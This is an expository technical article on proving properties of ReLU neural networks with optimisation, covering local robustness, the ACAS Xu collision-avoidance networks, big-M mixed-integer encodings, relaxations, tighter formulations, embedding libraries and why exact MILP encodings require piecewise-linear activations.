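# Optimisation-based verification of neural networks, and why it relies on ReLU activations

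## What a neural network verifier is asked to prove

Neural network verification means proving by mathematics, rather than by trial runs, that a trained neural network meets a stated requirement. It is a branch of formal verification, which does the same for software and hardware in general. The requirement is usually a claim that, for every input in some set, the output satisfies some condition. A verifier is a program that takes the network and the claim and tries either to prove the claim or to find an input that breaks it. The verifier has all the weights, so the network is a known mathematical function, but the claim is hard to prove because it covers infinitely many inputs.

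Much of the interest in neural network verification goes back to the discovery by Christian Szegedy and colleagues that small, deliberate changes to an input can make a network misclassify it. *Adversarial Robustness of Deep Neural Networks* (Meng, Bai and colleagues, 2022) traces the rapid growth of research on neural network security to this finding and the work that followed it. The question of whether small input changes can cause errors also arises when a network controls a machine that can crash.

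### Networks and properties

A feed-forward network passes its input through a sequence of layers. Each layer multiplies its incoming vector x by a matrix of weights W and adds a vector of constants b, which gives Wx + b. This is an affine map, and each entry of the result is the pre-activation of one neuron. The layer then applies an activation function to every pre-activation and passes the results on. *When Deep Learning Meets Polyhedral Theory* (Huchette, Muñoz and colleagues, 2025) points out that without activation functions the whole network would be a single affine map, however many layers it had.

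The most common activation function today is the ReLU, max(0, z), which leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. A ReLU neuron is either active (its output equals its pre-activation) or inactive (its output is zero). If the state of every neuron is fixed, the network is an affine function of its input. A ReLU network is therefore piecewise linear, with finitely many affine pieces, each defined on a region with flat sides.

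A property consists of an input set X and an output condition Y, and it holds if the network's output satisfies Y for every x in X. Much of the field's vocabulary follows the survey *Algorithms for Verifying Deep Neural Networks* (Liu, Strong and colleagues, 2019), which uses this form throughout.

The standard example is an image classifier that maps a picture of a handwritten digit to ten scores, one per digit, and answers with the highest-scoring digit. For a picture x₀ that the network classifies correctly, X contains every picture whose pixels each differ from those of x₀ by at most a small amount ε. Y requires the right digit to outscore the other nine. This property is called local robustness. X is a box with one dimension per pixel, which is convenient because linear inequalities describe a box exactly.

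The result is useful only if ε is well chosen. Meng and colleagues note that a negligible ε reveals little about real robustness, while a large one admits pictures so different from x₀ that a different label would be reasonable. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, a report by Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) on the field's annual contest, includes networks trained for robustness on CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs. One network classifies 83.54% of the test images correctly. With ε = 2/255, or two brightness steps on the usual scale of 0 to 255, a leading verifier proved that its classification was both correct and robust for 66.04% of the images. The verifier reached its time limit of 1,000 seconds per image on another 6.58%. A network of the same design trained for ε = 8/255 classified 57.19% of the images correctly,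 and the verifier certified 35.49%.

### ACAS Xu

The other example is ACAS Xu, a collision avoidance system for unmanned aircraft that has been the field's most popular test case since 2017. When another aircraft (the intruder) comes near, the system issues one of five advisories: clear of conflict, weak left, weak right, strong left or strong right. A weak turn is 1.5 degrees per second and a strong turn is 3 degrees per second.

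The original ACAS Xu design uses five lookup tables, one for each possible previous advisory (Boniol, Brunel and colleagues, 2026, *Compressing ACAS-Xu Lookup Tables with Binary Decision Diagrams*). Each table stores a precomputed cost for every advisory in each of nearly 90 million encounters on a grid. The tables take up gigabytes, which is a lot for certified avionics hardware, so the developers tried training neural networks to imitate them. The resulting 45 networks need less than 3 megabytes, according to *Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017).

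Seven numbers describe an encounter. Two of them, the previous advisory (five possible values) and the time until the aircraft lose vertical separation (nine values), determine which of the 45 networks runs. The other five are that network's inputs: the distance and direction to the intruder, its heading relative to the drone's, and the speeds of both aircraft. Every network has six hidden layers of 50 ReLU neurons, 300 in total, and five outputs, one score per advisory. The system chooses the advisory with the lowest score, whereas the digit classifier chooses the digit with the highest.

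Katz and colleagues wrote down ten properties for these networks. Their property 3 concerns an intruder that is straight ahead and coming closer. Its input set is:

- distance between 1,500 and 1,800 feet
- direction within 0.06 radians (about 3.4 degrees) of dead ahead
- relative heading of at least 3.10 radians, so almost exactly opposite
- own speed of at least 980 feet per second, and intruder speed of at least 960

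The output condition is that "clear of conflict" must not have the lowest score. This is a weak requirement if the aircraft are at the same altitude, because at those speeds they cover the gap between them in under a second. Katz and colleagues proved that the condition holds for all 42 networks they checked.

Other properties failed. Property 2 is that "clear of conflict" never gets the worst score of the five when the intruder is distant and much slower. It was false for 35 of the 36 networks in question. The team decided that the networks were acceptable because they are strongly biased towards repeating the previous advisory, and a previous advisory to turn can outweigh the distance. Property 8, which also concerns which advisory may follow a "weak left", failed on an input where the network's output did differ from the lookup table, and the remedy there was retraining. A counterexample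 shows that a network and a property are incompatible, but people must decide which to change.

Proving the ten properties also doesn't show that a network is a good copy of the table. Boniol and colleagues compared five of the networks with the tables point by point. The networks agreed on 92 to 99% of the points where the table gives "clear of conflict", but on only 57 to 70% of those where it calls for a turn. Disagreement is not necessarily dangerous, and Katz and colleagues cite early results in which a network's smooth output sometimes did better than the coarse grid. But *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe* (2022) analysed the networks together with the motion of the aircraft and found them unsafe. A property like number 3 covers one advisory at one moment, while safety depends on a whole sequence of them.

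### From a property to a minimisation problem

A property is a yes-or-no question, but it is easier to work with as a number. For the digit classifier, that number is the margin, which is the right digit's score minus a rival digit's score. The verifier looks for the smallest margin over all inputs in X, solving a separate problem for each of the nine rivals. A positive minimum proves that the right digit outscores that rival on every picture in X. If the minimum is negative, the picture that attains it is a counterexample, which anyone can confirm by running the network on it.

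Property 3 of ACAS Xu only requires some other advisory to score lower than "clear of conflict" at each input. The margin is therefore the score of "clear of conflict" minus the lowest of the other four scores, and it must be positive over the whole input set.

Bunel, Turkaslan and colleagues (2017), in *A Unified View of Piecewise Linear Neural Network Verification*, show that a verifier can check any combination of linear inequalities joined by "and" and "or" by minimising a single output. They append the property to the network as a few extra layers that compute this output. The "and" and "or" become maximum operations, which can be built from ReLUs and linear layers because max(a, b) = ReLU(a − b) + b. The property holds if the output's minimum over the allowed inputs is positive, and the size of that minimum measures by how much it holds.

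A verifier does not have to find the minimum margin, m, exactly. The margin at any allowed input is at least m, so a single input with a negative margin refutes the property. To prove the property, the verifier needs a positive lower bound on m. If its best lower bound is negative and every input it has tried has a positive margin, the property is still undecided.

### A network small enough to solve by hand

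The following network is small enough to check on paper, and the later sections use it again. It has two inputs, x₁ and x₂, each anywhere in [−1, 1], and one hidden layer with two ReLU neurons:

- z₁ = x₁ + x₂ and z₂ = x₁ − x₂
- h₁ = ReLU(z₁) and h₂ = ReLU(z₂)
- y = h₁ + h₂

The verifier must prove that y ≤ 2.5 for every allowed input. Equivalently, the margin 2.5 − y must never be negative. The verifier can check this by finding the largest possible y and comparing it with 2.5.

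Each neuron is active or inactive, which leaves four cases, and in each of them y is an affine function of the inputs.

| Sign of z₁ | Sign of z₂ | y in this region | Largest y |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| z₁ ≥ 0 | z₂ ≥ 0 | (x₁ + x₂) + (x₁ − x₂) = 2x₁ | 2 |
| z₁ ≥ 0 | z₂ ≤ 0 | x₁ + x₂ | 2 |
| z₁ ≤ 0 | z₂ ≥ 0 | x₁ − x₂ | 2 |
| z₁ ≤ 0 | z₂ ≤ 0 | 0 | 0 |

No input exceeds 1 in absolute value, so none of these expressions can exceed 2. The value 2 occurs along the whole edge x₁ = 1, for instance at x₂ = 0, where both neurons output 1. The true maximum is therefore 2, and the property holds with a margin of 0.5. Each hidden neuron can output 2, but they can't both do so at the same input.

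### Why testing and attacks cannot give a proof

Testing many inputs is the obvious alternative to a proof, but it can easily miss violations. For example, the property y ≤ 1.9999 is false for the small network, but the inputs that violate it form a sliver along one edge of the square, where a random point lands about once in 40,000 tries. Ten thousand random tests would probably all pass. Testing every input is also impractical for images. The small network has only two inputs, while a CIFAR-10 image has 3,072, and the box with ε = 2/255 can contain up to 5³⁰⁷² images even when counting only whole brightness steps.

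Adversarial attacks search for counterexamples more efficiently. The usual one, projected gradient descent, starts from some input, repeatedly takes a small step in the direction that shrinks the margin fastest, and moves back into X whenever a step leaves it. This often finds counterexamples quickly, and most verifiers run such an attack before trying anything harder. But the attack needs a local slope to follow. In a quarter of the small network's input square, both neurons are inactive and y is flat at zero, so an attack that starts there has no slope to follow. Restarting from many points helps, but a failed search still doesn't prove that there are no counterexamples because, as Bunel and colleagues point out, gradient descent doesn't show whether the minimum it has reached is the global one.

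Earlier certification work on ACAS Xu, for example, had tested the system in 1.5 million simulated encounters, but Katz and colleagues considered this insufficient to rule out faults in networks that accept a continuum of inputs.

Reporting a property as true without a proof sometimes makes no difference in practice. SobolBox, an entrant in the 2026 competition, samples inputs, improves the most extreme ones by local search, and reports a property as true if the range of outputs it has found contains no violation. Its developer calls those answers high-confidence but unsound. On the ACAS Xu problems, it answered 157 of 186 and incurred no penalty. On a set of 21 problems about image generators, Ladner and colleagues penalised two of its answers as incorrect. A user could not have told from the sampling which problems it would get wrong. To catch tools that wrongly report properties as true,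 the competition also includes SoundnessBench, a benchmark with counterexamples planted where gradient attacks are unlikely to find them.

### Soundness, completeness and four tools from optimisation

A verifier is sound if it never reports a false property as proved. Soundness alone is easy to achieve, since a program that answers "unknown" to everything is sound. A verifier is complete if it always reaches a yes or no answer, given enough time. That time can be very long because the problem is NP-complete for ReLU networks, so a complete verifier with a two-minute limit will in practice leave some questions unanswered. Liu and colleagues treat termination as a separate requirement and count a method as complete only if it never returns "unknown" and never reports a violation that isn't real. All the methods in their survey are sound in principle, and many give up completeness for speed.

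A linear program (LP) optimises a linear objective over real variables under linear constraints, and standard solvers find its true optimum efficiently. A mixed-integer linear program (MILP) is an LP in which some variables must be whole numbers, here 0 or 1. Such a variable can represent whether a ReLU neuron is active, but it makes the problem much harder to solve.

A relaxation replaces a hard problem with an easier one whose feasible set contains the original. Minimising over a larger set cannot give a higher minimum, so a positive minimum for the relaxation proves the property. A negative minimum is inconclusive, because it may come from a point that no real input produces. The standard remedy is branch and bound, which splits the problem into cases, bounds each one, discards those that are settled, and splits the rest again. The table of four cases above amounts to branching on every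 neuron without using bounds to reduce the work.

### Three families of verifier, and how far they have merged

Liu and colleagues classify verifiers by their use of optimisation, reachability and search. The usual families of verifiers fit this scheme reasonably well.

Optimisation verifiers write the network as constraints and look for the worst case. NSVerify and MIPVerify, for example, translate a ReLU network into a MILP. Set-propagation verifiers (the reachability group) push the whole input set through the network layer by layer and check whether the output set lies inside Y. ExactReach represents each set exactly as a collection of flat-sided regions, whose number can grow exponentially from layer to layer. Ai2 uses simpler shapes that contain the true set, which is faster but can leave a true property unproved.

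SMT (satisfiability modulo theories) verifiers come from logic. An SMT solver combines an engine that tries out different cases with a second solver that checks the arithmetic in each one. For a network, the cases are combinations of neuron states, and the solver checks whether any of them allows a counterexample. Reluplex, which Katz and colleagues built for ACAS Xu, is an SMT verifier. The survey classifies SMT tools as search combined with optimisation, which suggests that its categories overlap.

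The distinctions between kinds of verifier have since become less sharp. Bunel and colleagues showed that Reluplex and another SMT tool, Planet, are special cases of branch and bound. They branch by splitting on a neuron's state and compute bounds by relaxing the remaining neurons. *Lookahead Branching for Neural Network Verification* (2026) extends this description to current SMT-based solvers and to tools that propagate bounds on graphics processors.

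Several entrants in the 2026 competition combine methods from different families. The winner, α,β-CROWN, uses branch and bound with linear bounds propagated through the layers, and switches to a MILP for some smaller networks. NeuralSAT keeps the architecture of an SMT solver but uses over-approximations of the network to rule cases out. Vibecheck, which came second, combines bound propagation, two kinds of set propagation, MILP solving and branch and bound. Some differences between the families remain. For example, NNV, a set-propagation tool, can compute the complete set of inputs that violate a property, whereas a minimisation would return only one.

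Whatever the mixture, the obstacle is the number of combinations of neuron states. The two ReLU neurons in the earlier table had four, which a person can check by hand. One ACAS Xu network has 300 ReLU neurons, so a full table would have 2³⁰⁰ rows, about 2 × 10⁹⁰, even if most of them correspond to no input. Yet three of the 2026 entrants settled all 186 ACAS Xu problems, with 139 proofs and 47 counterexamples, under a limit of 116 seconds per problem. The next sections explain how a machine can find out that y never exceeds 2.5, and how it can do the same for networks whose tables are too large to write out.

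## Encoding a ReLU network exactly as a mixed-integer program

The table for the small network had one row for each combination of neuron states. A mixed-integer linear program (MILP) can describe all the rows at once. It gives each ReLU neuron a binary variable d, which is 1 if the neuron is active and 0 if it is inactive, and the solver chooses these values together with the input. Each extra neuron doubles the length of the table but adds only a few lines to the program.

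### One neuron

The function h = max(0, z) bends at zero, so a single linear equation can't describe it. Suppose, though, that the verifier already has numbers l and u such that l ≤ z ≤ u for every allowed input, with l negative and u positive. (A later section explains how verifiers compute them.) Four linear inequalities and the binary d then describe the neuron exactly:

- h ≥ 0
- h ≥ z
- h ≤ u·d
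- h ≤ z − l(1 − d)

When d = 0, h ≤ u·d becomes h ≤ 0, which together with h ≥ 0 forces h = 0. The inequality h ≥ z then requires z ≤ 0, so the neuron is inactive. The last inequality reduces to z ≥ l, which already holds because l is a lower bound on z.

When d = 1, the last inequality becomes h ≤ z, which together with h ≥ z forces h = z. Since h ≥ 0, z can't be negative, so the neuron is active, and h ≤ u·d reduces to the known bound z ≤ u.

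Every solution therefore has h = max(0, z). Conversely, any z between l and u has a solution, with d = 0 if z is negative, d = 1 if z is positive, and either value if z is zero. Gokavarapu (2025) proves both directions in *Proof-Carrying PWL Verification for ReLU Networks*. A verifier needs the first to rule out counterexamples that the network doesn't produce, and the second to avoid missing real ones.

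Optimisers call this a big-M encoding, after the letter they use for a constant large enough to make an inequality redundant. Here the constants are u and −l. A stable neuron needs no binary variable, because h = z when l ≥ 0 and h = 0 when u ≤ 0.

The proof relies on l and u being true bounds. If u were 0.5 for both neurons of the small network, whose pre-activations can reach 2, the inequalities would exclude every input with a pre-activation above 0.5. The solver would find a maximum y of 1 and "prove" the false property y ≤ 1.5. Bounds that are too wide never cause a wrong answer, but they can make the problem much slower to solve.

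### The whole network

The rest of the network is easier to encode because each affine layer z = Wx + b is already a set of linear equations. The outputs h of one layer are the inputs of the next. Linear inequalities on x describe the input set, and the objective is to minimise the margin. Gokavarapu shows that the encoding of the whole network is exact if every neuron's bounds are valid over the input set. For one ACAS Xu network, the encoding has at most 300 binary variables and 1,200 ReLU inequalities.

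A MILP solver tracks the smallest margin it has found at an actual input and a lower bound on the margin over all inputs. An ordinary optimisation runs until the two meet, but a verifier can stop as soon as they have the same sign, because two positive values prove the property and two negative values disprove it. Tsay, Thebelt and colleagues (2021) use this rule in *Partition-Based Formulations for Mixed-Integer Optimization of Trained ReLU Neural Networks*, which let them test larger networks than they could when they needed the exact worst case.

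Another option is to drop the objective, add the constraint that the margin is at most zero, and have the solver search for any feasible solution. If there is none, the property holds. Lomuscio and Maganti (2017) use this formulation in *An approach to reachability analysis for feed-forward ReLU neural networks*. It shows whether the property holds, but not by how much.

### The small network as a MILP

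In the small network, both pre-activations range from −2 to 2, so l = −2 and u = 2 for each neuron. The program is to maximise y = h₁ + h₂ subject to:

- −1 ≤ x₁ ≤ 1 and −1 ≤ x₂ ≤ 1
- z₁ = x₁ + x₂ and z₂ = x₁ − x₂
- h₁ ≥ 0, h₁ ≥ z₁, h₁ ≤ 2d₁ and h₁ ≤ z₁ + 2(1 − d₁)
- h₂ ≥ 0, h₂ ≥ z₂, h₂ ≤ 2d₂ and h₂ ≤ z₂ + 2(1 − d₂)
- d₁ and d₂ are each 0 or 1

Its optimum is 2, as in the table. To prove y ≤ 2.5, the solver only has to bring its upper bound on y down to 2.5.

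The solver usually starts by letting d₁ and d₂ take any value between 0 and 1, which turns the problem into a linear program (LP). This is a relaxation, so its optimum is a safe upper bound on y, and a short calculation gives it. Adding the two upper limits on h₁ cancels d₁ and leaves 2h₁ ≤ z₁ + 2, or h₁ ≤ z₁/2 + 1. The same holds for h₂. Therefore

y ≤ (z₁ + z₂)/2 + 2 = x₁ + 2 ≤ 3.

The LP reaches 3 at x₁ = 1 and x₂ = 0. Both pre-activations are 1 there, and setting d₁ = d₂ = 0.75 allows each neuron to output 1.5 instead of the true value of 1. Since 3 is more than 2.5, the relaxation alone doesn't settle the property, and the solver has to split the problem into cases.

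Now suppose that nobody worked out the range of the pre-activations and the program uses l = −100 and u = 100 to be on the safe side. The encoding is still exact, and with whole-number d₁ and d₂ the maximum is still 2. But the same calculation now gives h₁ ≤ z₁/2 + 50, so the relaxed bound is

y ≤ x₁ + 100 ≤ 101.

With d₁ = 0.505, the LP allows an output of 50.5 from a neuron that can never output more than 2. In a deeper network, this value would be passed to the next layer and loosen its relaxation too.

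### From a single M to MIPVerify

The first MILP verifiers for ReLU networks did not tailor the bounds to each neuron. Lomuscio and Maganti used one "sufficiently large" constant M in place of u and −l throughout. They proved that the program has a solution exactly when the network can produce an output in the set of interest. They tested the method on a controller that balances a pole on a moving cart by pushing the cart left or right. The network has four inputs, three hidden layers of 16 neurons and one output score for each direction. For example, they showed that the score for pushing right is at least 100 higher than the score for pushing left whenever the pole leans 4 to 5 degrees to the right and the cart is slow and near the middle of its track.

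Other groups had similar ideas at about the same time. *Feed-Forward Neural Networks as a Mixed-Integer Program* (Aftabi, Moradi and Mahroo, 2024) credits Chih-Hong Cheng and colleagues with using MILPs to find how large a perturbation a network can withstand, and Matteo Fischetti and Jason Jo with using them to construct adversarial examples. Cheng's group used symmetric bounds, −M and M, while Fischetti and Jo gave each neuron separate lower and upper bounds, l and u.

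MIPVerify, introduced in *Evaluating Robustness of Neural Networks with Mixed Integer Programming* (Tjeng, Xiao and Tedrake, 2017), keeps the separate bounds and concentrates on making them tight. It computes them only for the small box of images around x₀. It starts with a fast method and uses a slower, more accurate one only if the neuron's sign is still uncertain. Liu and colleagues describe MIPVerify as a direct extension of Lomuscio and Maganti's tool, NSVerify, that doesn't require the user to choose M.

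Tjeng and colleagues measured how much each design choice helped by removing it. They tested a digit classifier with 4,804 ReLUs, using ε = 0.1 on pixel values from 0 to 1.

| Version of MIPVerify | Mean time per image |
| --- | --- |
| Complete | 3.5 seconds |
| Slower bounding method used from the start | 7.8 seconds |
| Bounds computed for all possible pictures | 58 seconds, plus about an hour once |
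| Symmetric bounds, −M and M | 4,598 seconds |

Replacing a neuron's own bounds l and u with symmetric bounds ±M, where M is the larger of −l and u, can loosen the relaxation. For example, a neuron with l = −1.5 and u = 0.5 outputs 0 when z = −0.5. The relaxation allows an output of up to 0.25 with the neuron's own bounds and up to 0.5 with ±1.5. In a deep network, such errors build up from layer to layer.

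On this classifier, MIPVerify found an adversarial example for 4.38% of the images in the test set and proved the rest robust. This was the first exact figure of its kind for a digit classifier. For a version of the network trained for ε = 0.4, an attack using projected gradient descent found adversarial examples for 39.22% of the images, while MIPVerify showed that the true figure was 48.98%. On the related task of finding the smallest change that alters the classification, MIPVerify was 100 to 1,000 times faster than Reluplex.

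The largest network in the experiments had 107,496 ReLUs, far more than any complete verifier had handled before, and MIPVerify ran out of time on only 0.31% of the images. However, the network misclassified 72.93% of unaltered test images. A digit classifier with 500 ReLUs was harder to verify. It took 312 seconds per image on average, and MIPVerify could only bound its error under attack between 14.36% and 30.81%. The number of unstable neurons explains much of the difference in difficulty. The 500-ReLU network had 298 of them on average, while the classifier with 4,804 ReLUs had 121.

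Recent tools still use this encoding. *Mini-Batch Robustness Verification of Deep Neural Networks* (2025) presents BaVerLy, a verifier that extends the encoding to check the boxes around several images together.

### Other layers

Many other common layers can be encoded in a MILP because they are also piecewise linear. Several of them are combinations of ReLUs and affine maps.

| Layer | How to write it | Binaries per output |
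| --- | --- | --- |
| Leaky ReLU (slope a below zero, 0 < a < 1) | a·z + (1 − a)·ReLU(z) | 1 |
| Absolute value | 2·ReLU(z) − z | 1 |
| Clipping to [−1, 1] | ReLU(z + 1) − ReLU(z − 1) − 1 | 2 |
| Convolution, average pooling | weighted sum of nearby values | 0 |
| Residual link | sum of a layer's output and an earlier layer's output | 0 |
| Batch normalisation after training | multiply by a constant and add a constant | 0 |

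A convolution is an affine layer in which each output depends on a small patch of the image and all patches share the same weights. A residual connection carries a layer's output past one or more later layers and adds it back in, which can be encoded with one linear equation. Huchette and colleagues note that an ordinary feed-forward network can also imitate this connection with extra neurons that pass the value along.

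Batch normalisation rescales each neuron's values using their mean and spread. During training these come from the current batch of examples, so the operation isn't linear. After training they are fixed, so the operation becomes an affine map that the verifier can merge into the layer before it.

Max-pooling outputs the largest of several values v₁, …, vₖ. Tjeng and colleagues give each value a binary aᵢ, require exactly one of the binaries to be 1, and add two inequalities for each value:

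- h ≥ vᵢ
- h ≤ vᵢ + (1 − aᵢ)(U − lᵢ)

Here lᵢ is the lower bound on vᵢ and U is the largest upper bound among the other values. If aᵢ = 1, then h = vᵢ. If aᵢ = 0, the largest value is one of the others, so h is at most U. The upper limit on h, vᵢ + U − lᵢ, is at least U, so it has no effect.

Bounds on the inputs to a maximum can shrink the mixed-integer program before the solver starts. If three inputs lie in [0, 1], [2, 5] and [3, 4], the verifier can leave out the first because the third is always larger. MIPVerify does the same with a classifier's output scores to rule out labels that can't have the highest score.

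The binaries in this encoding also identify the largest value, so they can encode argmax, the step that turns scores into a decision. This is useful when the decision determines something else, such as which ACAS Xu network to use next. ACAS Xu picks the lowest score, so the signs must be reversed. Argmax changes abruptly where two scores tie for largest, and because a MILP can't express strict inequalities, it allows either answer there. This is conservative for a safety proof, because the property must then hold for both answers.

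### Input sets

Boxes are the simplest input sets, but any set with flat sides works. For example, to limit the total change to a picture rather than the change to each pixel, a verifier can introduce a variable tᵢ for each pixel, require tᵢ ≥ xᵢ − x₀ᵢ and tᵢ ≥ x₀ᵢ − xᵢ, and limit the sum of the tᵢ to ε. These constraints are linear and need no binary variables. A limit on the straight-line distance from x₀ gives a round set, which needs a quadratic constraint and so a more general solver.

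The input set can also be a union of several flat-sided sets. The program can use a binary variable for each set to select one, or the verifier can run separately on each. Blurring with unknown weights can also be encoded, because each pixel of the blurred picture is a weighted sum of the original pixels and is therefore linear in the weights. Rotation by an unknown angle can't be encoded directly, because the pixel values are not linear in the angle.

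### Tighter formulations

Even with the best possible l and u, the relaxation of the small network gave only 3, partly because the big-M inequalities depend on the inputs only through their weighted sum z. *Strong mixed-integer programming formulations for trained neural networks* (Anderson, Huchette and colleagues, 2018) illustrates this with a single neuron, h = max(0, x₁ + x₂ − 1.5), whose inputs lie between 0 and 1, so l = −1.5 and u = 0.5.

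At the input (1, 0), the pre-activation is −0.5, so the true output is 0. With d = 0.5, however, both upper limits on h equal 0.25, so the relaxation allows the point ((1, 0), 0.25). The tightest convex relaxation excludes this point. It is the convex hull of the neuron's input-output pairs, which consists of those pairs and all their weighted averages. Because (1, 0) is a corner of the square, it isn't an average of any other allowed inputs, so the only output the hull allows there is 0. The inequality h ≤ 0.5x₂ holds for the neuron's true output at every input in the square and excludes the false point.

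The relaxation's error can be arbitrarily large. Anderson and colleagues take a neuron that adds up an even number n of inputs, each between −γ and γ, and set the inputs alternately to γ and −γ. The true output is 0, but the relaxation allows γn/2. The first neuron of the small network is the case n = 2 and γ = 1. It outputs 0 at the input (1, −1), but the relaxation allows 1.

Their remedy is an ideal formulation, meaning one in which every corner of the relaxed feasible set already has d equal to 0 or 1. It replaces the two upper limits on h with a whole family. Let the neuron compute z = w₁x₁ + … + wₙxₙ + b, and let mᵢ and Mᵢ be the smallest and largest values of wᵢxᵢ over the box. Each inequality in the family says that h is at most b·d plus one term for each input, and that term is either

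- wᵢxᵢ − mᵢ(1 − d), or
- Mᵢ·d.

Choosing the first kind of term for every input gives h ≤ z − l(1 − d), and choosing the second kind for every input gives h ≤ u·d. The big-M encoding includes these two members of the family but none of the members that mix the two kinds of term.

For the small network, the mixtures are enough to prove the property. Taking the second kind of term for x₁ and the first for x₂ gives h₁ ≤ d₁ + x₂ + (1 − d₁), which is h₁ ≤ 1 + x₂. The same choice for the other neuron gives h₂ ≤ 1 − x₂. Adding them gives y ≤ 2, the exact maximum, without splitting into cases. The mixtures are rarely enough for larger networks. As Anderson and colleagues point out, a formulation that is ideal for each neuron is not necessarily ideal for the whole network.

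The family has 2ⁿ members, which is about 10¹⁵ for a neuron with 50 inputs, but the solver needs very few of them. It can solve the relaxation with only the big-M inequalities, then pick the smaller of the two terms for each input at that solution. This single pass over the inputs gives the inequality that the solution violates most, if it violates any. The solver adds that inequality as a "cut" and solves the relaxation again. At Anderson and colleagues' false point, the procedure produces h ≤ x₂ − 0.5d. The right-hand side is −0.25 there, so the cut excludes the point.

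Another ideal formulation avoids the exponential family of constraints, but it gives every neuron its own copy of all its inputs. By a formula from Anderson and colleagues, the hidden layers of an ACAS Xu network would need 13,055 continuous variables instead of 305. Anderson and colleagues compared the options on 100 problems about a small digit classifier, with a limit of 30 minutes each. The averages below are geometric means, adjusted to reduce the influence of very short times.

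| Formulation | Average time |
| --- | --- |
| Big-M with their cuts | 174 seconds |
| Copies of the inputs | 890 seconds |
| Big-M with the solver's standard cuts | 1,233 seconds |
| Big-M with no cuts | 1,800 seconds (no problem solved) |

Tsay and colleagues looked for a compromise between the big-M encoding and the convex hull. They divide a neuron's inputs into a few groups, treat each group's weighted sum as a single input, and write the convex hull for those sums. Using one group is equivalent to the big-M encoding, and using one group per input gives the full convex hull. Splitting a group always tightens the relaxation but adds variables, so the solver has fewer cases to examine but takes longer on each.

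Splitting a neuron's inputs into two groups was often the best choice in the verification tests. On the larger of two convolutional networks for CIFAR-10, with the wider of two perturbation limits, the big-M encoding solved 40 problems within an hour each, compared with 72 for two groups and 35 for four. Grouping inputs with similar weights worked better than grouping them at random.

### Libraries that embed trained networks

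Several libraries can add a trained network to an optimisation model, so users don't have to write these inequalities by hand. The network usually stands in for part of a larger system that is hard to describe with equations. For example, an engineer might train a network to imitate a chemical reactor and then search for the best settings for the whole plant. Verification is the special case in which the model contains little besides the network, the input set and the property to be checked.

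Dowson, Parker and Bent (2025), in *MathOptAI.jl*, compare the five most prominent libraries. The table gives part of their comparison.

| Library | Modelling language | Solvers | Convolution | Activations besides ReLU include |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| OMLT | Pyomo, JuMP | many | yes | sigmoid, tanh |
| Gurobi Machine Learning | gurobipy | Gurobi | no | none |
| PySCIPOpt-ML | PySCIPOpt | SCIP | no | sigmoid, tanh |
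| GAMSPy | GAMS | many | yes | leaky ReLU, sigmoid, tanh |
| MathOptAI.jl | JuMP | many | yes | leaky ReLU, sigmoid, tanh |

The Gurobi Machine Learning library dates from November 2022, according to slides by Achterberg (2023), who leads research at the solver company Gurobi. At about the same time, Gurobi reported that version 10 of its solver was more than ten times faster on certain models with embedded ReLU networks. Gurobi's *Supported Regression models* still lists only dense and ReLU layers in strict sequence, and it rules out residual links in networks imported through the ONNX exchange format, even though such links are easy to encode.

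MathOptAI.jl is the newest of the five. It reached version 1.0 on 31 August 2026 (Dowson, Kof and Parker, 2026, *MathOptAI.jl v1.0 is released*) and now also works with a second modelling tool, ExaModels.

The libraries offer more than one way to write a ReLU, and the choice affects whether the result is a proof. GAMSPy's standard version (GAMS, 2025) is the big-M encoding from the start of this section. It takes l and u from the variable's bounds and uses a default if they are missing, so a user who forgets to bound the inputs may end up with something like the ±100 example. GAMS also lists two versions without a binary variable. Both write h = z + s, with h and s at least zero, and require at least one of them to be zero. One states this requirement as a product, h·s ≤ 0, and the other as a special kind of constraint that some MILP solvers can branch on directly. Neither needs an M, but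 if the solver drops the requirement to form a relaxation, h has no upper limit.

By default, MathOptAI.jl passes max(0, z) to the solver unchanged. Dowson and colleagues' first example uses this default with Ipopt, which looks for a local optimum. A local optimum is often good enough for choosing plant settings but, like the result of a gradient attack, it can't prove a property. To prove one, the user has to select one of the mixed-integer versions and a solver such as HiGHS.

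The same caution applies to the library's "gray-box" mode, which gives the solver only the network's values and derivatives at particular points, not its equations. This mode can handle networks with hundreds of millions of parameters, but global solvers can't use it because they need the equations. A library that supports sigmoid or tanh also doesn't necessarily have a MILP encoding for them. OMLT and MathOptAI.jl, for instance, can write a sigmoid as a nonlinear equation, which a MILP solver can't accept.

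## Why exact methods need piecewise-linear activations

Some of these libraries accept a sigmoid or tanh, but none can encode either function as an exact MILP, because no such MILP exists. The sigmoid, 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ), is a smooth S-shaped curve that rises from 0 to 1, and tanh has a similar shape but rises from −1 to 1. Linear constraints and whole-number variables can describe any finite collection of flat pieces, but not a curve.

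### What a MILP can describe

The graph of a function is the set of all its input-output pairs. For one ReLU with z between −2 and 2, the graph is two line segments, a horizontal one from (−2, 0) to (0, 0) and a rising one from (0, 0) to (2, 2). The graph of the small network is a surface with four flat patches, one for each row of its table.

The same holds for larger networks. A network with n ReLUs has at most 2ⁿ affine pieces, one for each combination of neuron states. Over a bounded input set with flat sides, the graph is therefore a union of finitely many polytopes, which are bounded convex sets with flat sides. (A line segment and a single point both count as polytopes.)

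*Mixed-integer linear representability, disjunctions, and Chvátal functions* (Basu, Martin and colleagues, 2017) gives the standard definition of what a MILP can describe. A set S is MILP-representable if there is a finite list of linear inequalities with rational coefficients, possibly with extra real and whole-number variables, such that a point belongs to S exactly when some values of the extra variables satisfy every inequality. In the ReLU encoding, the extra variable is d. Requiring rational coefficients is not a restriction here, because every weight a computer stores is rational.

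Robert Jeroslow and James Lowe worked out in the 1980s which sets qualify. By their theorem, S is MILP-representable if and only if there are finitely many polytopes P₁, …, Pₖ with rational corners, and finitely many vectors r₁, …, rₜ with whole-number entries, such that S consists of exactly the points

p + n₁r₁ + … + nₜrₜ,

where p lies in one of the polytopes and n₁, …, nₜ are whole numbers from 0 upwards.

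If S is bounded, all the vectors must be zero, because repeatedly adding a non-zero vector to a point would eventually move it outside any bounded region. So a bounded set has an exact MILP encoding only if it is a finite union of polytopes, and every such union with rational corners has such an encoding.

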